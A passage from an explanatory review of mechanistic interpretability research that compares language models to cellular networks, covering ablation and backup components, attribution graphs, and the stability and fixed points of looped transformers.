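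The size of this effect depends on what the researcher substitutes for the head's output. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in a small model mattered most. The divisor shrank on about 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, and on all of them when they used zeros. Zeroing a head that had been supporting the right token sometimes raised that token's logit. Reports of an ablation should therefore state the replacement value.

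*Rethinking Circuit Completeness* found backups for missing parts among heads with the same function. The later *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from corrupted text, and tests whether recovery depends on particular heads. It disables 4, 6 or all 8 heads in a layer by making them attend equally to every available token, with three random groups of each size. The larger groups matter if the heads back each other up in pairs, because about half the time, none of three random groups of 4 would include both heads of a given pair.

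Geneticists know that a cell lacking a gene can look normal because another gene does the same job, and that only the loss of both shows what either one does. That is why Santos and colleagues reduced both forms of Raf, MEK and ERK together in PC-12 cells. A cell can also compensate through feedback. If it loses one protein, it can respond by making more of another over the following hours, and that second protein can in turn affect whatever caused the increase.

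Within a forward pass, a language model's later layers cannot affect its earlier ones, so removing a layer leaves everything before it unchanged, as McGrath and colleagues note. They describe the late MLPs as having a "negative-feedback/erasure effect", but no signal returns to the attention layer. The attention layer raises a logit directly and lowers it through the MLP, which is an incoherent feed-forward loop, like the one that lets R adapt. It is also unclear why models compensate for a missing layer, since none goes missing in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would favour models that can do without it.

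### How much interaction there is

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. This avoids relying on a substitute network that might behave differently from the model. They then drew attribution graphs of the pieces, but they do not regard these graphs as a full explanation. A graph shows how strongly one piece influenced another on a prompt, but not the formula that connects them, and nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Similarly, a biologist cannot calculate how a network will behave from its wiring diagram without the rate laws.

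To see how complicated the missing formulas might be, Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured how much the pieces interact inside the MLPs. They scored each pair by multiplying the overlap in the neurons the two pieces feed by the overlap in the tokens on which they are active, scaled so that a piece scores 1 with itself. If two pieces share half of their neurons and the second is active on a fifth of the tokens where the first is, the score is 0.1. In the first layer, most scores were far below 1. Many of the large ones were between pieces that belong together, or involved a few pieces that interact with nearly everything.

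This is milder than the worst case, in which every piece would interact with every other. One reason to expect it is that two unrelated calculations in the same layer would spoil each other's results if they interacted. But Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation very preliminary, and the score does not measure whether an interaction affects the output. The second layer had many more large scores, possibly because the method split that layer badly.

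Bushnaq and colleagues trained the pieces so that any combination of those not needed for a prompt could be removed without changing the output. They then searched for the most damaging combination, measuring the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Removing certain groups of supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore wrecks the output, although a researcher who tried groups at random would be unlikely to find them. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect complete protection against such a search, because it can exploit faint noise in parts of the model that are otherwise idle.

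Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, provide indirect evidence that many contributions add up. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they kept only the most important links for each prompt and blocked the rest. Keeping about 0.1 per cent of the links (some 5,000 for a 100-token prompt in a typical model) recovered the most likely next token, and keeping about 1 per cent recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the total probability. Adding more links improved accuracy slowly and smoothly, which they interpret as many fairly independent paths accumulating. That is plausible, but a smooth curve averaged over thousands of prompts could also hide strong interactions on individual prompts. The links they kept may also leave out backups, since one input of each OR gate is enough to reproduce the output.

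### Graphs as sources of hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of how a model works. The nodes suggest which features matter and the edges suggest how, and the researchers test these hypotheses by intervening on the original model. For example, on the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that works out the last digit and another that estimates the size of the answer. When they reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit had changed to that of 9 + 9 and the size estimate had survived, as the graph predicts.

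When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the 9 in 59, the same reasoning predicted 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the calculation would break, but the predicted result was wrong. They report that their interventions generally agree with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations, which is consistent with the rank correlation of 0.72 from their broader test, where attention was frozen.

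The graphs are worth drawing because they narrow a transcoder's millions of features down to a few dozen that a researcher can test singly and in pairs, much as a wiring diagram guides a biologist's experiments. This is weaker support for the explanations that researchers then write, because they usually choose their tests from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also hold the MLP outputs fixed across the layers where they intervene, apart from the change they make, so MLPs in those layers cannot compensate for it.

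Researchers who test only pairs of nodes in the graph will miss interactions with features outside it. For example, a backup feature that becomes active only after another feature is removed is absent from the graph of the intact run. A researcher could find it by removing the other feature, letting attention and the later layers change in response, and recording which previously inactive features become active.

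## Analysing models that feed their output back into themselves

Language models can contain two kinds of feedback loop. In ordinary text generation, each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A looped transformer also applies the same block of layers several times to its own internal state before it chooses a token. Developers use this design to give a model more computation without adding weights.

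Explaining a 500-token reply would require 500 attribution graphs, one for each forward pass, and each would treat the text written so far as given. A looped transformer runs its whole loop within one pass, so a researcher could draw a single graph by treating each iteration as a new set of layers. A four-layer block applied 32 times would give a graph 128 layers deep. But the graph would not show what another 32 iterations would do to the state.

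### Treating the loop as a map

To find out where a loop leads, researchers can analyse it much as they would a network in a cell. Sussillo and Barak took this approach to trained recurrent neural networks in 2013. For a looped transformer, the steps are:

1. Write one turn of the loop as a map, a rule that takes the current state and gives the next one.
2. Run the map for many more turns than the model normally uses, from several starting states.
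3. Check whether the state reaches a fixed point, repeats a cycle, or keeps drifting.
4. Linearize the map at any fixed point to see whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks.
5. Work out what each turn computes, by reading the state and by changing it.

The test for stability differs slightly from the one for rate equations. Each turn multiplies a small disturbance by some factor, and the fixed point is stable if that factor is between −1 and 1. A state made of many numbers has many such factors, called eigenvalues, and the fixed point is stable if their largest absolute value, the spectral radius, is less than 1.

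For example, suppose each turn replaces Y with 10/(1 + Y²). The fixed point is 2, and each turn multiplies a small disturbance there by a factor of −1.6, so the disturbance changes sign and grows by 60 per cent. Y ends up jumping between about 9.9 and 0.1. The same jumps were an artefact when a reader updated two proteins in turn, but a looped transformer does update this way. If each turn instead averaged the old Y with the formula's result, the fixed point would still be 2, but the factor would be −0.3 and the loop would settle.

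### Whether the state settles

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested four looped models on 256 school-level maths problems. They ran each loop for 128 turns and measured how far the state at each earlier turn was from the final state.

| Model | Layers in the loop | Typical turns in training | Input added again on each turn | State over 128 turns |
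|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | no | keeps drifting |
| Huginn-0125 | 4 | 32 | yes | settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | yes | settles |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | yes | settles |

The state has a different resting value after each layer. In the retrofitted Llama, for instance, it moves through the same six points on every turn. This is not an oscillation like that of MPF, because the state after any given layer is the same on every turn. Blayney and colleagues prove that if the block has reached a fixed point, every layer has too. They also prove that attention patterns change little from turn to turn once the state itself changes little, and their measurements fit this. A graph of one turn would then describe all later turns of the same run, but it would still not show how attention would respond to a change.

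In Huginn, about 0.02 per cent of tokens did not settle, and some of these repeated a cycle. When the researchers put a long description of an AI persona before each problem, the share rose to 0.14 per cent, and about 2.8 per cent of the problems contained at least one such token. They chose the detection thresholds by eye and warn that the exact figures depend on this choice. Their program counted a token as settled if its state pointed in nearly the same direction as the final state on at least 90 per cent of turns, so it would classify a small, steady oscillation as a fixed point.

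Measuring only the direction of the state can also mislead when the state keeps growing. Blayney and colleagues also looped untrained 12-layer networks with different arrangements of normalization. Most settled if they received the input again on every turn, and none settled without it. One unstable network appeared to settle because each turn changed the direction of its growing state less and less.

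### Making a loop stable

The four trained models differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show what makes a loop settle or whether settling matters. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained several versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model that differed in one number, ρ, which sets how much of the old state each turn carries over. Without the contribution of the nonlinear layers, each turn would be

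next state = ρ·(current state) + input

With an input of 1, the state settles at 1.33 if ρ is 0.25, but grows by 1 on every turn if ρ is 1. A value of ρ below 1 lets the state settle, just as the removal term in the equation for R lets R settle.

The researchers trained these models with an average of 8 turns and at most 16, then ran them for up to 128. With ρ at 1, the state kept growing, and the model got worse at predicting text beyond the trained range. With ρ at 0.25, the state stayed bounded and the quality of the predictions stayed about the same. This is fairly strong evidence that stability lets a loop keep working for more turns than it was trained on, at least in a small model of this design.

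A looped model's state can be stable while its answers are wrong. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, trained one-layer looped transformers to add four-digit numbers using four turns of the loop. When normalization left the running total untouched, the model worked for a while beyond four turns, but the state grew and accuracy collapsed. When normalization included the running total, the state stayed bounded but soon settled where the answers were wrong.

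Yang and colleagues tried to get both properties by adding a penalty to training whenever a turn enlarged small disturbances. They also varied the number of turns during training. The addition model then stayed at 100 per cent accuracy however many turns it ran. They used the same method, called STARS, to train Ouro 1.4B further on 400,000 maths problems. The table gives the average accuracy on five maths benchmarks:

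| Model | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ouro with ordinary further training | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Ouro with STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

STARS raised peak accuracy and reduced the fall after it, but accuracy still dropped by almost 9 points between four and eight turns. The larger model therefore does not settle on its best answer.

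Some loops are too short for their long-run behaviour to matter. Gao, Chen and colleagues (*Loop the Loopies!*, 2026) built looped models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters that apply each layer only twice, because they found that the benefit of further turns, relative to the extra training computation, fell quickly. The spectral radius is a poor guide to behaviour over two turns. Suppose a state has two parts, a and b, and each turn replaces a with 0.5a + 10b and b with 0.5b. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the fixed point at zero is stable. But if a disturbance raises b from 0 to 1, a rises to 10 on the first turn, stays there on the second, and does not fall below 1 until the eighth. A researcher would learn more about a two-turn loop by unrolling it into an ordinary stack of layers.

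### What each turn computes

Knowing that a loop settles does not explain what it does before then. Blayney and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick the answers to science questions from Huginn's state after each turn of the loop. The classifiers improved for about the first ten turns and then levelled off, so the loop was adding usable information in those turns. But nobody knows what the correct state after the third turn should be for such a question.

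Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, avoided this problem with a puzzle that has a known answer at every step. A prompt lists the links of a ring of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. The model must name the node at the end of the walk. The researchers compared a four-layer block applied eight times with an ordinary 32-layer model, which does as many layers of computation but has eight times as many weights. They trained each model five times at three learning rates, which set how far the weights move in each training step:

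| Learning rate | Looped model solved the puzzle | Ordinary model solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The looped model is therefore easier to train, although the ordinary one can also learn the puzzle. The two solve it differently, which their answers alone would not have revealed. Sesodia and colleagues trained probes to find each node of the walk in the model's internal state. In the looped model, the nodes appeared in order, roughly one hop per turn. In the ordinary model, on a four-hop walk, the probes could not read any node after the starting one in the first 25 layers, and then all four appeared between layers 26 and 30.

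The number of hops per turn also depended on how many turns the model had in training. With 16 turns for an eight-hop walk, two of the three runs examined made about one hop per turn and finished by turn 12. With only four turns, the model made several hops in a single turn.

A probe can find information that the model does not use, so the researchers ran the model on two prompts with the same ring but different starting nodes. Partway through, they took the part of the state that the model uses to write its answer, copied it from one run into the other, and let the remaining turns finish. In two of three trained models, a copy made after the second turn or later always led to the answer for the prompt it came from. In the third model, the copy had to come after the sixth turn. This shows that the model continues the walk from whatever state it holds. But when the copied state came from a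 prompt with a different ring, only one of five models correctly continued along the new ring, so the state probably holds more than the current position.

The models in these experiments had at most about 26 million parameters and were trained on walks of every length. Lu and colleagues had earlier found little sign of a step-by-step chain in Huginn, which was trained on ordinary text. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the earlier method of reading the state may have missed some steps, but they do not claim that ordinary training produces such a chain.

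### Tracing training examples to turns

In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) estimate how a training example's influence on a model varies from turn to turn of the loop. They build on a method that estimates how much training on one example helped the model with another by comparing the changes that each would make to the weights. A looped transformer uses the same weights on every turn, so the change for one example is a sum with a term for each turn. Calculating the terms separately can reveal an example that helps on early turns and harms on late ones, even though its total influence is near zero.

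The researchers applied this to a one-layer looped model that decides whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. It had trained on strings of up to 21 digits but was always correct on strings of 40. On the string 0101…, the influence of the training examples peaked every fourth turn. The state also nearly repeated every four turns, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The researchers sorted the states into four groups and replaced the model's final step with a table that gave "odd" or "even" for each group. The table was always right on other alternating strings and on about 93 per cent of the 40-digit test strings.

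Kaissis and colleagues call this a limit cycle, but the repetition may come from the input string. After each digit of 0101…, the running count of ones is even, odd, odd, even, and then the pattern repeats. A model that processed one digit per turn would show a four-turn cycle on this string and a different pattern on others. To test whether the model sustains the cycle by itself, a researcher would have to disturb the state partway through and see whether the cycle returned.

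In a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, the influence of training examples on maths problems grew almost exponentially with each turn. The last turn usually accounted for at least half of the total, however many turns the model ran. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model keeps an internal count of its turns. A loop that is settling would give the same result without counting. If each turn halves a disturbance, a small change to the weights on one turn affects the answer half as much as the same change one turn later, so the last turn accounts for slightly more than half of the total effect. Measuring how fast disturbances shrink in this model would help decide between the two explanations.

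### Solving for the fixed point

If a loop will settle at a fixed point, a model can calculate that point directly instead of running the loop a set number of times. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) built language models that do this, which they call attractor models. In these models, an ordinary transformer makes a first guess, and a smaller looped part refines it until it almost stops changing.

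Whether the loop converged depended on its starting state and its input. In models with 60 million parameters, 99.7 per cent of tokens converged within the allowed number of steps when the loop started from the transformer's guess, compared with 71.3 per cent when it started from zero. When the loop started from the guess but did not receive it again on each step, 12.4 per cent converged. The researchers trained a separate model for each version, so the differences reflect training as well as the starting state, and they do not show that any one model has several fixed points. Testing for that would require running the same model on the same input from different starting states, as Sha and colleagues did with frog-egg extracts.

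The loop also had little effect by the end of training. As training went on, the transformer's guess moved closer to the fixed point, and the largest model, with 770 million parameters, performed about as well without the loop as with it. A researcher who studied only how the finished model answers would therefore miss most of the loop's contribution, which was to help train the transformer.

Training such a model requires the total effect of each weight on the settled state, including effects that travel round the loop many times. This total is a sum with no last term, unlike the sum over paths in an attribution graph, but it is finite if the later terms shrink fast enough. If a change halves on each trip round the loop, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2. If it keeps 0.9 of its size on each trip, the total is 10. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad kept only the first term. This cut the memory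 needed for training to about a fifth and made the predictions about 0.4 per cent worse on their measure, so the later trips probably mattered little to what these models learned.

### A known map with a very large state

Fixed points, stability and dependence on the starting state mean the same thing for a looped transformer as for a cell, but the practical difficulties differ. A biologist has to estimate the rate constants, whereas the weights of a language model are known exactly. A researcher can also save the model's state at any turn, change one part of it and rerun the model from there, as Sesodia and colleagues did.

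Calculating all the eigenvalues of a looped transformer's linearized map is impractical because the model's state is so large. With 1,000 tokens and 2,000 numbers for each, the state has 2 million numbers, and the map is a table of 4 trillion. Yang and colleagues instead multiplied a random disturbance by the map, which can be done without writing out the table. Repeating the multiplication usually isolates the disturbance that grows fastest, and its growth factor per multiplication is an estimate of the spectral radius. To save time in training, they multiplied only once, using the map linearized at the model's current state instead of at the fixed point. Their estimate is therefore rough for any one example, though they argue that it is accurate on average.

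Researchers often plot the state on two axes chosen to capture most of its movement. This works well if the movement is simple, but the plot cannot show a slow drift or a second fixed point in a direction it leaves out. The axes also have no natural meaning. On a phase portrait of a genetic toggle switch, each axis is the amount of one protein, but researchers have to work out what a direction in a language model's state represents.

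This also matters for safety. A model that reasons in written text leaves a record that people can read. Blayney and colleagues warn that moving the reasoning into a looped state makes it harder to interpret and control, and they call for more research before developers deploy such systems at scale.

### Generating text

When a model generates text, its state is the text so far, which grows with every token and so never repeats. But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and if it always chooses the most probable token, the text it can read determines everything that follows. If that same stretch of text recurs, the model will repeat itself indefinitely. With a limit of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this must eventually happen, but the number of possible stretches has about 4,700 digits, so the guarantee is of no practical use. Chatbots usually choose at random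 among the likely tokens, so a researcher has to run the same prompt many times, as with a stochastic simulation of a cell.

A loop in which each turn replaces the whole text would be easier to study. For example, a model could paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on. A fixed point would be a sentence the model returned unchanged, and a two-turn cycle would be a pair of sentences it kept turning into each other.

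Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, tracked the internal activity of GPT-2-medium, an early model with 24 layers, as it wrote 256 tokens per run. Some prompts called for reasoning and others asked the model to repeat a word. The researchers also ran the reasoning prompts with very random token choices, with some attention heads removed, and with noise added to the weights. They scored each run by combining two measures from brain research: how strongly activity at one moment relates to activity much earlier, and how much the synchrony between parts of the model varies over time. Scores were consistently higher for reasoning prompts on the intact model than for repetition prompts, very random token choices or a damaged model.

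The score may not reveal much about how the model works. Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23 but recorded only from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10. Information moves only forward through the layers, so the damage could affect the recorded layers only through the tokens that the damaged model wrote. The early layers were intact in all five conditions, so the recorded activity depended only on the text. If the intact model had read the damaged model's text, it would have received the same score.

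Another limit is that each condition had 15 runs but used only 10 prompts, so some runs shared a prompt. The score also favours a level of long-range correlation typical of waking human brains, and there is no particular reason to expect that level to be best for a language model. Nor does the score show whether the text is heading towards a repeating cycle or how it would respond to a disturbance. A researcher could test the response to a disturbance by changing one token partway through a reply, keeping the random choices the same, and checking whether the later text returned to its original course.
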